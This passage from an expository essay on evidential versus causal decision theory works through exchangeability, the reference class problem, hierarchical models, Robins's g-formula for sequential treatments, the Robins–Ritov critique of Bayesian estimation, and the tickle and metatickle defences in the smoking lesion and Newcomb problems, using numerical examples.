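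Lindley and Novick apply the same reasoning to a treatment trial that shows Simpson's paradox, like the table of 850 patients. They divide the patients by sex, but suggest imagining a genetic type instead if it seems odd for a patient's sex to be unknown. Among type A patients, 60% recovered with treatment and 70% without. Among type B patients, 20% recovered with treatment and 30% without. Yet overall, 50% of treated patients recovered and only 40% of untreated patients did, because type A made up three quarters of the treated group and a quarter of the untreated group.

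Suppose a new patient does not know her type. She judges herself exchangeable with the trial's patients in how recovery depends on type and treatment, so she uses those four rates. But she sees no reason why her unknown type should influence her decision, so she does not judge herself exchangeable with them in how treatment is associated with type. If half the population is type A, her chance of recovery is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% with treatment and 50% without, so she should decline it.

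Lindley and Novick then use the same numbers in a farming example. The treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and type A becomes growing tall. A farmer's new plant will grow tall or short in response to its variety, as the earlier plants did, so the farmer can judge it exchangeable with them in height and yield together, given variety. The farmer should therefore use the overall rates of 50% and 40% and plant the white variety. As with the 850 patients, identical figures support opposite choices, here because the new patient and the new plant are exchangeable with the data in different respects.

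Lindley's 1982 paper extends the point to unmeasured variables. Someone who decides whether to take a drug after reading a trial's results is making "a reasoned choice in the light of the results", but the trial's patients did not come to take it that way. She is not exchangeable with the treated patients if an unmeasured variable influenced both treatment and outcome in the trial, but she can be if it influenced only one of them or neither. Random allocation prevents such variables from influencing who gets the treatment, which is why randomized trials are so useful to people outside them.

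Lindley and Novick treat exchangeability as a person's judgement, not a property of the external world. Two people can therefore accept the same records and disagree about which individuals the records apply to. Lindley and Novick cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who argued in 1958 that a genetic factor might explain the association between smoking and lung cancer, and that the association might then disappear if someone else controlled who smoked. Lindley said that people who still doubted in 1982 that smoking causes cancer were unable to make some of the exchangeability judgements that a clearer experiment would have allowed.

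### The narrowest reference class

A closely related difficulty is the reference class problem. One person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the data do not show which frequency to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) traces philosophers' discussion of the problem through John Venn's work of 1866 and Hans Reichenbach's in the twentieth century.

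They use a variant of a legal puzzle as an illustration. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Ten of the attendees were former boy scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three attendees were Canadian, and 2 of them paid. The frequency of paying is therefore 1% in the whole crowd, 90% among the former scouts and 67% among the Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian former boy scout there, so there are no data on others like him.

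These particular counts show that Alfred paid, though none of the three frequencies does. Only ten people paid, but they included nine scouts and two Canadians, so at least one of them was a Canadian scout, and that can only be Alfred. An agent who conditions on all the counts together becomes certain of this, but an agent who picks a class and copies its frequency misses it.

If 50 people had paid, the counts would not settle whether Alfred had paid. An agent who considered all arrangements of payments that fit the counts equally likely would be 99.8% confident that he had, which is higher than the frequency of paying in any of his groups. Paying would be rare in the crowd and common in both of the small groups he belongs to, so belonging to each is evidence that he paid. But an agent who suspected that Canadian scouts were unusually reluctant to pay would use a different prior and be less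 confident.

Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a class to a credence about one of its members. To choose the class, Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest one for which adequate statistics exist. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, identifies the narrowest relevant class with the one that the agent's total relevant evidence picks out. In Schurz's example, someone lives in a region where it rains on 20% of days, and the barometer falls in a way that indicates a 95% chance of rain tomorrow. That person should be 95% confident that it will rain.

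The rule works well when the narrowest class is large. But it sets no standard for how many cases are adequate, and it provides no way to choose between overlapping classes, such as scouts and Canadians, when neither contains the other. It also misleads an agent deliberating about the smoking lesion. Her narrowest class consists of people who smoke after working through an expected-utility calculation like hers, and she has no records of such people. If she falls back on the next class with adequate data, smokers in general, she gets the 27.5% chance of cancer that makes EDT look foolish. On this reading, the naive follower of EDT is following Reichenbach's rule, which leaves out what she knows about her own reasons because nobody has collected statistics on it.

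Schurz avoids this result with the separate assumption that, given the agent's evidence, her act is probabilistically independent of every relevant circumstance it does not influence. Smoking then cannot be evidence of the lesion, so she keeps the 14% figure. Schurz acknowledges that the assumption excludes various versions of Newcomb's problem, where an earlier prediction depends probabilistically on the choice. It therefore doesn't help anyone who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and one-boxing.

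Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that theories of probability other than frequentism, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief, face their own versions of the reference class problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise denies that relabelling an individual's probability as a credence solves the problem, since it remains unclear which objective facts should constrain that credence. So although conditioning on all the data is good advice, an agent still has to decide how data about each group bear on her.

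### Pooling narrow and broad groups

A hierarchical model removes the need to choose one reference class. Suppose an agent's local clinic has treated three people for her illness, two of whom recovered, while the national recovery rate is about 40%. With direct inference, she must use either 67% or 40%, depending on whether three cases are enough. In a hierarchical model, each town has its own recovery rate, and these rates vary around a common average. The agent uses data from the other towns to form a prior for her own town's rate, then updates it on the three local cases.

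If that prior is centred on 40% and worth 10 cases, it has the same effect as 4 recoveries among 10 earlier patients. Her credence that she will recover is then

(4 + 2)/(10 + 3) = 6/13 ≈ 46%.

How many cases the prior is worth depends on how much towns differ. In the table below, the second column gives the standard deviation of the towns' rates around 40%, and the last two columns give the agent's credence after a few local cases and after many.

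| Prior worth | Spread of towns' rates | After 2 recoveries in 3 | After 200 recoveries in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 35 points | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| 10 cases | 15 points | 46.2% | 65.8% |
| 1,000 cases | 1.5 points | 40.1% | 46.2% |

Three local patients add almost nothing to what the agent knew if towns hardly differ, but they move her estimate most of the way to the local rate if towns differ a great deal. With no local patients, she can still use 40%. If she has records from many towns, she can estimate how much towns differ instead of guessing. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, a 2022 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that in the simplest such model, how far to pool the groups depends on the variation among them relative to the uncertainty about each.

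The post also recalls that in a 1972 discussion of such models, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether an exchangeable prior was realistic for schools when records showed that schools differ widely. But exchangeable groups need not be alike. The agent can expect recovery rates to vary enormously between towns and still treat the towns as exchangeable, as long as she has no idea which have the higher rates. If she learns that one town's patients are much older, she should add age to the model and treat the towns as exchangeable only given age. Kempthorne's worry is justified when a modeller has such information and leaves it out.

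### Three ways to use data about other people

The critic in the 2014 forum exchange offered a follower of EDT three options. She could use data only from people who reason as she does, use data from everyone and keep every correlation, or use data from everyone and break some of the correlations. All three assume that she must decide once, overall, how similar other people are to her. In a generative model, she can decide this separately for how common the circumstances are, how acts come about, and how outcomes depend on both.

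The first option leaves her with no data if nobody else in the records reasons as she does. But a drug's effect on the body rarely depends on how the patient reasoned about taking it, so she has no reason to discard the data on how it affected other patients. People who reason as she does matter mainly for the factor that describes how acts come about. Records of such people would help to show whether choices made by deliberation are correlated with hidden circumstances.

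Selecting people who match her on a recorded trait can also mislead her. Lindley and Novick began their work with an educational experiment in which two groups of students took a test and then learned by different methods. A test measures ability imperfectly, so a given score probably indicates more ability in a strong group than in a weak one. A new student is therefore not exchangeable with everybody who got the same score. She would want to compare herself with students of the same underlying ability, which nobody recorded.

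Someone who keeps every correlation judges herself exchangeable with the people in the records in all the variables together, including the act. This is a strong claim for someone who is still deliberating. In Lindley and Novick's trial, treatment looks better to the new patient only if choosing it would make her over 25 percentage points more confident that she is type A than declining it would. That threshold is half the difference between the treated and untreated groups in their share of type A patients.

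An agent who takes the third option, breaking some of the correlations, leaves the data unchanged. Like Lindley and Novick's new patient, she uses the trial's recovery rates for each type and drops only the assumption that type and treatment are correlated in her own case.

The critic objected that EDT gives no guidance about which correlations to break. For example, the critic asked whether the agent in the smoking lesion problem should also drop any link between smoking and cancer among people with the same lesion status. Most people would answer correctly when the variables have names like "smoking" and "cancer", the critic argued, but would not know the answer if they had only unlabelled columns of numbers. The commenter replied that unlabelled columns are not a problem if the agent's model relates them properly to her own situation.

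The cases of the patient and the farmer show that the reply is right about the numbers, since no rule based only on their tables could lead both to good decisions. EDT cannot extract the right model from data alone, but neither can CDT. CDT's followers distinguish the two cases by drawing different causal graphs, which they also get from outside the tables.

The critic has a stronger point about the habits that each rule encourages. A follower of CDT has to consider what the act influences before she can calculate anything. A follower of EDT can put 27.5% into her formula without noticing that she has made a judgement about her own case. Lindley and Novick also recommend causality as a useful guide to judging exchangeability, and the order of events in time as a guide to causality, although they decline to define a cause. The commenter's reply therefore makes the judgement about one's own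 case part of building the model, without showing that anyone could make it with probabilities alone.

### What the data can settle about the prior

A hierarchical model removes the need to choose a single reference class, but an agent still has to choose which traits to include, which groups to treat as exchangeable and how strongly to pool them. Roth and Tolbert similarly argue that training a machine learning model amounts to automatically finding groups of similar people, which does not avoid the reference class problem for any one person.

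They are more optimistic about predictions for large numbers of people. Suppose two models fit the data equally well on every group checked so far, but for another group of 1,000 patients, one predicts an average recovery rate of 30% and the other predicts 60%. Those patients form a new reference class. At least one model must be wrong about the group, and if 45% of the patients recover, both are. Statisticians can correct the faulty model and look for further disagreements, so two equally well-supported models cannot keep differing substantially about a large share of the population.

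This procedure can settle how far to pool the towns' data, because patients' outcomes in every town test the predictions. It helps much less with an agent's beliefs about her own choice. Two people may agree on every recovery rate in Lindley and Novick's trial and still disagree about whether a patient who deliberates is more likely to choose treatment if she is type A. The trial's data cannot settle that, because the trial did not record how anyone deliberates. Lindley held that only extended experimentation can bring people with different exchangeability judgements into agreement. Here, the experiment would have to let people who don't know their genetic type choose for themselves whether to take the treatment, then test whether those who chose it were more often type A.

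## Treatment decisions from medical records

HIV patients who receive HAART, a combination of antiretroviral drugs, die more often than patients who don't, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. In online discussions, Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, asked defenders of EDT whether a new patient should get it. In Shpitser's view, a follower of EDT has to compare the two death rates and would therefore withhold a treatment that saves lives. Shpitser thought that anyone who corrected in any way for how sick the patients were would be using CDT.

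### Shpitser's four problems

Shpitser then set four problems for defenders of EDT. In each, a new patient comes from the same population as the people in the records, and the doctor knows nothing else about her. The records are so large that the prior hardly matters, and everyone agrees about what causes what. The defender has to reach the right decision with no more information than Shpitser uses, and without any causal vocabulary. Shpitser's solutions give these chances of a bad outcome under treatment a:

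1. *A randomised trial.* Chance alone decided who got the drug. The raw death rate is correct: P(death | a).
2. *A recorded confounder.* Doctors chose whom to treat by looking at vital signs c, which they wrote down: Σ P(death | a, c) × P(c), summed over c.
3. *Treatment in two stages.* Chance decided who got a first dose, a₁. Doctors then recorded a test result r and took it into account in deciding on a second dose, a₂. Something hidden may affect both the test result and survival: Σ P(death | a₁, r, a₂) × P(r | a₁), summed over r.
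4. *An intermediate variable.* Something hidden affects both treatment and disease, but the conditions for Pearl's front-door rule hold, with m as the measured quantity through which the treatment works: Σ P(m | a) × [Σ P(disease | a′, m) × P(a′)], summed over a′ and then over m.

The formula for a recorded confounder gave 63.6% and 43.8% for the 850 patients. In Shpitser's example of an intermediate variable, a treatment protects against stomach cancer by introducing useful gut bacteria.

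Suppose that half the population is prone to stomach cancer for some hidden reason, and that 80% of the prone people and 20% of the others take the treatment. The bacteria are present in 90% of people who take it and 10% of people who don't. The bacteria cut the risk of cancer from 50% to 40% in prone people and from 20% to 10% in the others. In the records, 35% of treated people get cancer, but only 25% of untreated people do.

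The front-door rule corrects this. Among people with the bacteria, 34% of the treated and 16% of the untreated get cancer. Half the population takes the treatment, so these average to 25%. Among people without the bacteria, the rates are 44% and 26%, which average to 35%. The new patient's risk is therefore 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 35% = 26% with treatment and 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 35% = 34% without it. She should take it, even though nobody measured what makes people prone to cancer.

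### Two doses with a test in between

Shpitser remarked that even causal inference researchers got problems like the two-stage one wrong until the late 1980s. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, credit the solution to Robins, a physician turned statistician, who published it in 1986. Robins showed that the standard analysis of the time could mislead whether or not it adjusted for changes in a patient's condition between treatments.

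Some invented numbers show why. Half the patients are frail and half are robust, but nobody records which. A coin toss decides who gets the first dose. Without it, 90% of frail patients and 40% of robust ones have a bad test result, and with it 60% and 10% do. Doctors then give the second dose to 80% of the patients with bad results and 20% of the others. A frail patient has a 60% risk of death and a robust one a 20% risk, and each dose takes 5 percentage points off. For 4,000 patients, the records look like this:

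| First dose | Test result | Second dose | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Bad | No | 260 | 124 | 47.7% |
| No | Bad | Yes | 1,040 | 444 | 42.7% |
| No | Good | No | 560 | 144 | 25.7% |
| No | Good | Yes | 140 | 29 | 20.7% |
| Yes | Bad | No | 140 | 69 | 49.3% |
| Yes | Bad | Yes | 560 | 248 | 44.3% |
| Yes | Good | No | 1,040 | 284 | 27.3% |
| Yes | Good | Yes | 260 | 58 | 22.3% |

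Both doses together lower every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Yet 306 of the 820 patients who got both doses died (about 37%), compared with 268 of the 820 who got neither (about 33%). The death rate was higher among patients who got both doses because 68% of them were frail, compared with 32% of those who got neither.

Comparing only patients with the same test result makes the first dose look harmful. Among patients with bad results and no second dose, 49.3% of those who had the first dose died, against 47.7% of those who hadn't, and the other three comparisons show the same gap. The first dose improves test results, so a patient who has a bad result despite it is more likely to be frail (86%) than one who has a bad result without it (69%). Similarly, a good result is less reassuring in someone who has had the first dose.

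The formula for a recorded confounder does better, but it still gives only about a third of the true benefit. It weights the rates for bad and good results equally because half of all patients had bad results. This puts the risk at 36.7% with no doses and 33.3% with both. The error is to assume that a new patient has a 50% chance of a bad result whether or not she gets the first dose.

The solution, which Robins called the g-formula, weights each death rate by the chance of that test result given the first dose:

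no doses: 0.65 × 47.7% + 0.35 × 25.7% = 40%

both doses: 0.35 × 44.3% + 0.65 × 22.3% = 30%.

| Doses | Raw death rate | G-formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.7% | 40% |
| First only | 29.9% | 35% |
| Second only | 40.1% | 35% |
| Both | 37.3% | 30% |

### The g-formula as a posterior predictive probability

Robins's formula follows from ordinary probability. Let f stand for whether the new patient is frail. If she is to get doses a₁ and a₂ whatever her test result, her risk of death is

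Σ Σ P(f) × P(r | a₁, f) × P(death | f, a₁, r, a₂), summed over f and r.

Nobody recorded f, so the doctor has to rewrite this in terms of things that somebody did record. In the records a coin toss decided the first dose, so P(f) equals P(f | a₁). Bayes' theorem then turns P(f | a₁) × P(r | a₁, f) into P(r | a₁) × P(f | a₁, r). The earlier doctors looked only at the test result when they decided on the second dose, so P(f | a₁, r) equals P(f | a₁, r, a₂). Summing over f now leaves

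Σ P(r | a₁) × P(death | a₁, r, a₂), summed over r.

The doctor has to learn these probabilities from the records, D. Suppose her model has one parameter for the share of bad results with the first dose, one for the share without it, and one for the death rate in each of the table's eight rows, all with independent priors. The earlier doctors' habits in giving the second dose add a factor to the likelihood, but the factor doesn't involve any of these parameters, so it cancels when she rescales. The parameters stay independent in the posterior, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. So with θ for all the parameters,

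P(death | a₁, a₂, D) = ∫ Σ P(r | a₁, θ) × P(death | a₁, r, a₂, θ) × P(θ | D) dθ = Σ P(r | a₁, D) × P(death | a₁, r, a₂, D).

This is the g-formula with posterior predictive probabilities in place of frequencies. With uniform priors it gives 40.0% for no doses and 30.1% for both.

Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, also derive the formula from the laws of probability. They start from the final outcome and work back one stage at a time, as decision theorists do with any sequence of choices. They use diagrams for convenience, but their argument doesn't need a causal graph. They label each probability with a regime, such as "what the doctors did" or "the plan under consideration", and state what must be the same under both regimes.

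Dawid and Didelez call the main requirement stability. Given a patient's history so far, each possible next event must have the same probability under the plan as it had in the records. This could fail in their example of extra tutoring at home, which may affect a pupil differently if a school imposes it than if the pupil asks for it. Stability could also fail if the earlier doctors acted on unrecorded information about their patients. In the two-dose example, suppose the doctors were more likely to give the second dose to patients who looked frail. The patients in each row who got it would then be frailer than those who didn't, and the row's death rate would be wrong for a new patient.

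Dawid and Didelez stress that records from a single regime can never establish stability. A follower of EDT who computes the risks from conditional probabilities therefore has to assume it, just as Shpitser assumes a causal graph.

### Choosing dose by dose

One defender of EDT answered the HAART problem by supposing that the doctors follow EDT. A doctor choosing the second dose has seen the test result, so she conditions on it. The defender argued that the result screens off the patient's hidden health from the doctor's decision, which makes conditioning on the dose equivalent to intervening. Shpitser objected that one cannot simply condition on the result. Conditioning on it removes any effect the first dose has through the result and creates a spurious link between the first dose and hidden health, the same link that made the first dose look harmful in the table.

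The defender agreed about the first dose, but pointed out that a doctor who is deciding on it has not yet seen any result and so does not condition on one. She does need to predict what the doctor at the next stage will do. In the example, the second dose cuts the risk by 5 points after either result, so the second doctor will give it. The first doctor therefore expects a risk of

0.35 × 44.3% + 0.65 × 22.3% = 30% if she gives the first dose, and

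0.65 × 42.7% + 0.35 × 20.7% = 35% if she doesn't.

Both doctors give the drug, as CDT also recommends. I.e. each conditions on everything she has observed, and on nothing that she hasn't.

Shpitser replied that a follower of EDT needs a theory connecting the observations to causal effects, and cannot borrow one from CDT and remain a follower of EDT. This reply concerns how the defender knows that the earlier doctors relied only on the test result, which the table does not show. It does not affect the arithmetic. But the objection that EDT must use the raw death rates fails, because those rates describe patients whose second dose depended on their test results, while the new patient's doctors intend to give it whatever her result is.

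### Choosing a whole policy

A doctor could choose a policy in advance instead of deciding one dose at a time. A policy is a rule that specifies an act for every situation the agent might reach. The two-dose problem has eight policies, because the doctor can give or withhold the first dose and has four rules for the second: always, never, only after a bad result, or only after a good one. Giving everyone the first dose and giving the second only after a bad result leads to a 33.25% risk of death, which is higher than the risk from always giving both. Richardson and Rotnitzky observe that for real drugs, the best policy almost always depends on how the patient responds, since doctors have to stop treatment when it becomes toxic.

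Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that EDT has two natural versions for sequences of choices. They are interested in AI systems that are part of the environment they act in, so that a system's acts can be evidence about facts hidden from it. In both versions, the value of an act a after a history x is

V(x, a) = Σ P(e | …) × [U(e) + V(x, a, e)], summed over the possible next observations e,

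where V(x, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy. The versions fill the gap differently:

- Action-evidential: P(e | x, a). The agent conditions on its next act.
- Policy-evidential: P(e | x, a, π). The agent also conditions on its later acts following the policy π.

For CDT, the term in the gap is P(e | x, do(a)). Everitt and colleagues prove that adding interventions on later acts does not change this probability, because an intervention on a later act is not evidence about anything earlier. CDT therefore has only one version.

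In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and might later meet a kitten. Under both versions of EDT, the agent leaves the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection. But the policy-evidential agent also takes the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. Suppose half of all agents are infected, the agent is sure to meet a kitten, and 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet it. The policy-evidential agent then starts with a 20% credence that it is infected, while the action-evidential agent starts with 50% and goes to the doctor.

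The two versions can also give different results for HAART. A doctor might assume that her own later choice will follow the earlier doctors' habits, so that she expects to give the second dose with probability 80% after a bad test result and 20% after a good one. This assumption doesn't distort her estimate if she reasons dose by dose. She predicts the test result from the first dose alone, conditions on the second dose only after imagining that she has seen the result, and gets 30% for both doses.

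If she conditions on a whole policy, however, her plan to give the second dose becomes evidence that the test result will be bad. For a patient who gets both doses, the chance of a bad result rises from 35% to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.13) = 68%, and the calculated risk of death is 37.3%, which equals the raw rate. If she compared all eight policies this way, she would choose the first dose alone, because its risk of death would appear to be 29.9%, although it is actually 35%. Shpitser's description of EDT therefore fits a doctor who evaluates whole policies and applies the choice model from the records to her own decisions.

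Everitt and colleagues partly protect her by requiring that the agent still want to follow a policy at each later stage. The second dose lowers the risk after either result, so only policies that always include it qualify. She then compares an expected death rate of 37.3% with the first dose to 40.1% without it and gives both doses, although the death rate she expects is wrong.

But she has no good reason to include those habits in her model of her own choice. A plan to give both doses regardless of the result is, by definition, independent of the result. The defender in the forum discussion argued similarly that someone who chooses a policy in advance is responding only to the records, so the choice provides no evidence about the new patient's health. With that choice model, both versions of EDT give the same answer as CDT and the g-formula. The parasite case is harder because the agent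 is choosing for itself, and the parasite may influence the agent's policy. A doctor choosing for somebody else rarely has this problem.

### Known treatment probabilities that a Bayesian ignores

Real patients have hundreds of recorded measurements instead of one test result, so most combinations of values occur once or never, and statisticians have to fit a model instead of counting cases. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe how ordinary models can fail here, a problem Robins called the null paradox. Suppose neither dose affects survival. The chance of each test result still depends on the first dose, and so does the death rate among patients with the same result. These two dependences have to cancel exactly in the g-formula. Standard models such as logistic regression generally can't make them cancel, so with enough data a statistician who uses one is practically certain to find an effect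 that doesn't exist.

Robins and the statistician Ya'acov Ritov published a more general challenge to Bayesian methods in 1997. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, presents an extended version in which a statistician wants to estimate the average of many people's unknown chances of some outcome. Each person has a known probability of being sampled, which varies from person to person. The statistician learns only the sampled people's outcomes.

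Suppose a trial has 10,000 patients. Half of them each have a 90% chance of getting a drug, and 40% of this group would recover with it. The other half each have a 10% chance, and 60% of them would recover with it. If all the patients took the drug, 50% would recover. The trial treats about 4,500 people from the first group, of whom 1,800 recover, and 500 from the second, of whom 300 recover, so the recovery rate among treated patients is 42%.

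A statistician who knows the treatment probabilities can correct this by weighting each treated patient by 1 divided by her probability w of being treated:

(1,800/0.9 + 300/0.1) / (4,500/0.9 + 500/0.1) = 5,000/10,000 = 50%.

This is a version of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works because each treated patient from the second group represents ten patients like her, nine of whom went untreated.

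Suppose a Bayesian believes that the treatment probabilities are unrelated to the patients' chances of recovery. Those probabilities then drop out of her posterior, just as the earlier doctors' habits cancelled in the derivation of the g-formula, and she ends up near 42%. More data would make her more confident of this wrong answer, because the standard error shrinks but the bias does not. Even a bias of 1 percentage point would exceed the standard error of about 0.7 points with 5,000 treated patients, and it would be 14 times the standard error with 500,000.

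With only two groups, she can give each group its own recovery rate, as in the formula for a recorded confounder, and she gets 50% too. Ritov reports that Bayesians, including Datta and Polson, have proposed doing this in general, by letting the chance of the outcome vary freely with the known probability. The resulting estimate is close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. This is harder when everyone has a different probability, because there are no large groups to average over. A Bayesian then needs a prior over how the outcome might vary with the probability.

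Ritov accepts that some priors produce good estimates, but denies that they express anyone's beliefs. In Ritov's version, somebody who knew nothing about the outcomes set the sampling probabilities to save money on a different survey. An honest Bayesian might allow for a weak connection between these probabilities and the outcomes, but Ritov argues that matching Horvitz–Thompson requires a much stronger one, so the Bayesian would be choosing her prior for the estimate it gives.

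This is a serious objection to priors that treat unrelated-looking quantities as exactly independent. It is weaker for medical records, because doctors usually choose treatments with the patient's prospects in mind. A doctor's 90% probability of treating a patient is evidence about how ill the patient was, so a Bayesian who lets recovery depend on that probability is reporting what she believes. The requirement of total evidence also supports using the treatment probabilities, since she has observed them. But she still has to specify how strong the dependence might be, and with hundreds of measurements per patient, her answer can matter a great deal.

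Randomised trials offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on her answer. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) applies Robins and Ritov's result to these trials. The experimenters set the treatment probabilities themselves, so an unbiased estimate of the drug's effect always exists, however complicated the relation between the measurements and the outcome. In an observational study, the statistician has to estimate the treatment probabilities too, so recording every confounder doesn't guarantee that an unbiased estimate exists.

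More recently, in *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) try to keep a prior while avoiding a model of everything else. Many different populations share the same average treatment effect, so the effect alone doesn't determine how probable the data are. A standard Bayesian therefore has to put priors on how doctors choose treatments and how outcomes depend on every measurement, and those priors can distort the estimated effect in ways that are hard to foresee. Javurek and colleagues instead put a prior directly on the effect and update it with a loss function, which measures how badly each possible effect fits the data. For a suitable class of loss functions, they prove that moderate errors in the estimated treatment probabilities and outcome rates have little influence on the result.

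Javurek and colleagues aim for ranges that contain the true effect about as often as they should in repeated samples. Their updated distribution does not come from conditioning one joint distribution on the records, and they do not intend it to approximate the result of doing so, so their method gives up part of what a follower of EDT wanted from a generative model. A doctor can reasonably use such a range to set her credences, but her reason would be the method's reliability, which she has to judge separately from her beliefs about the patients.

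## The smoking lesion when the agent can observe its own desires

A doctor choosing for a patient has to rely on what she can measure, but the smoker in the lesion problem is choosing for herself and knows whether she wants to smoke. The 27.5% cancer rate among smokers doesn't account for that desire. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, her desire is evidence about the lesion before she acts.

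### Adding desire to the population

Suppose that 87.5% of people with the lesion and 12.5% of the rest have a strong desire to smoke. Of the people with the desire 90% smoke, and of those without it 10% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. This reproduces the smoking rates of the original population:

with the lesion: 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 80%

without the lesion: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 20%.

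As before, 20% of people have the lesion, and cancer strikes half of them and 5% of everyone else. For 20,000 people the counts are these:

| Desire | Smoke | People | With the lesion | With cancer | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4,950 | 3,150 | 1,665 | 33.6% |
| Yes | No | 550 | 350 | 185 | 33.6% |
| No | Yes | 1,450 | 50 | 95 | 6.6% |
| No | No | 13,050 | 450 | 855 | 6.6% |

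Smokers as a whole still get cancer far more often than non-smokers, because 77% of smokers have the desire and only 4% of non-smokers do. But among people with the desire, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people without it.

A woman who notices that she has the desire should therefore put her risk of cancer at 33.6% whether she smokes or not. With the same utilities as before, smoking is worth 1 − 10 × 0.336 = −2.36 and not smoking is worth −3.36, so EDT recommends smoking. Noticing the desire already raised her estimated risk, and abstaining would not lower it. Someone without the desire has a 6.6% risk either way, so she can also do as she likes.

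She doesn't need to know how strongly the desire indicates the lesion. Suppose that 95% of people with the lesion and 5% of the rest had the desire, and that five in six people with the desire smoked, compared with one in six without it. The smoking rates would still be 80% among people with the lesion and 20% among the rest. Her risk would be 42.2% instead of 33.6%, but again it would be the same whether or not she smoked. She does need to assume that the lesion affects smoking only through the desire, which would be false if the lesion acted on the choice itself. Records that listed people's desires could be used to test this assumption for the population. If it holds, people with the desire should smoke at the same rate whether or not they have the lesion.

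This is an ordinary use of total evidence, and evidence other than the desire could have the same effect. If a scan showed that she had the lesion, her risk would be 50% whether or not she smoked, and regardless of her desire. The desire is useful because she can notice it without a scan.

### The tickle defence

Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence of EDT. According to Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the name comes from the assumption that the gene or lesion causes a noticeable "tickle", which supplies all the evidence the act would otherwise supply. Ellery Eells developed the most influential version in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of EDT, published a related defence in 1981.

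Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) applies the argument to the smoking lesion in detail. Ahmed thinks a realistic lesion would produce smoking through the agent's desires and beliefs, much as addictive drugs increase the desire for more. The lesion would not interfere with how she reasons from them to a decision, or with how she carries out that decision. If she already knows what she wants and believes, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her decision.

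If Ahmed is right, EDT and CDT agree in realistic cases of this kind, and critics of EDT lose their most persuasive examples. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, similarly holds that the two theories give the same results in normal circumstances, so we cannot use intuitions about familiar decisions to settle which is correct. He prefers EDT for other reasons, including that CDT is more complex. A critic can still stipulate an unrealistic lesion that bypasses desire. But few people have firm intuitions about what someone should do when a lesion partly controls her choices, so such a case is weaker evidence against EDT than the original seemed to be.

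### Metatickles and Newcomb's problem

Nobody feels a tickle when a predictor puts a million dollars in a box. Eells argued that a rational player has a substitute, which philosophers call a metatickle: a proposition T that describes her own beliefs and desires. Something about her must have allowed the predictor to forecast her choice. Call it C, the common cause of her choice and the forecast. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in formulas, which come to this:

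1. C can influence a rational agent's act A only by influencing her beliefs and desires. Given those, the act is equally probable with or without C: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so once she knows T, her act is no evidence about C: P(C | A and T) = P(C | T).
3. Her act bears on the state of the world S, here the million in the box, only by being evidence about C. So P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

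Once the player knows her own mental state, she is equally confident that the million is there whichever choice she considers. Two-boxing is then worth 1,000 more under EDT, as it is under CDT, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

One objection is that C could influence the agent's decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires. Knowing whether a player follows EDT would certainly help a predictor. Eells replied that a rational agent will expect her training and general make-up to overwhelm any such influence. She could also include her decision rule in T, since she presumably knows what it is.

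Eells and Jeffrey welcomed the agreement with CDT. But a defender of EDT such as Ahmed, who wants it to recommend both smoking and one-boxing, has to explain why self-knowledge removes the correlation in the smoking lesion but not the one in Newcomb's problem.

### How deliberation might remove the correlation

Eells's argument assumes that the player knows her beliefs and desires, but these may change as she thinks. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore modelled deliberation as a process in which the player's credence that she will take both boxes rises while two-boxing has the higher expected utility and falls while one-boxing does. As she becomes surer of what she will do, she learns less about the forecast from her choice, and once she is certain she learns nothing from it.

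With the usual payoffs, EDT favours taking one box as long as the player's confidence of getting the million is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given that she takes one box than given that she takes both. A player who starts out undecided therefore becomes more inclined to take one box until that difference shrinks to exactly 0.1 points. She stops there because two-boxing would look better if she became any more inclined to take one box. She ends up almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

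Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the player has no reason to stop deliberating there, because she may have more to learn about her own attitudes while her act and the forecast are still correlated. Huttegger assumes that the correlation keeps shrinking, however sure the player is of her choice. She may lean towards one box at first, but she always ends up taking both. This result holds for a wide range of models, though it follows largely from the assumption, because any player who wants more money will take the extra thousand once deliberation has removed the correlation.

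Huttegger accepts that a player's choice can still be evidence about the forecast after she has finished deliberating, if she believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. She then believes that something other than her credences, utilities and the decision rule she endorses influences what she does. Huttegger says that such a player does not see herself as acting with integrity, and allows that EDT may tell her to take one box.

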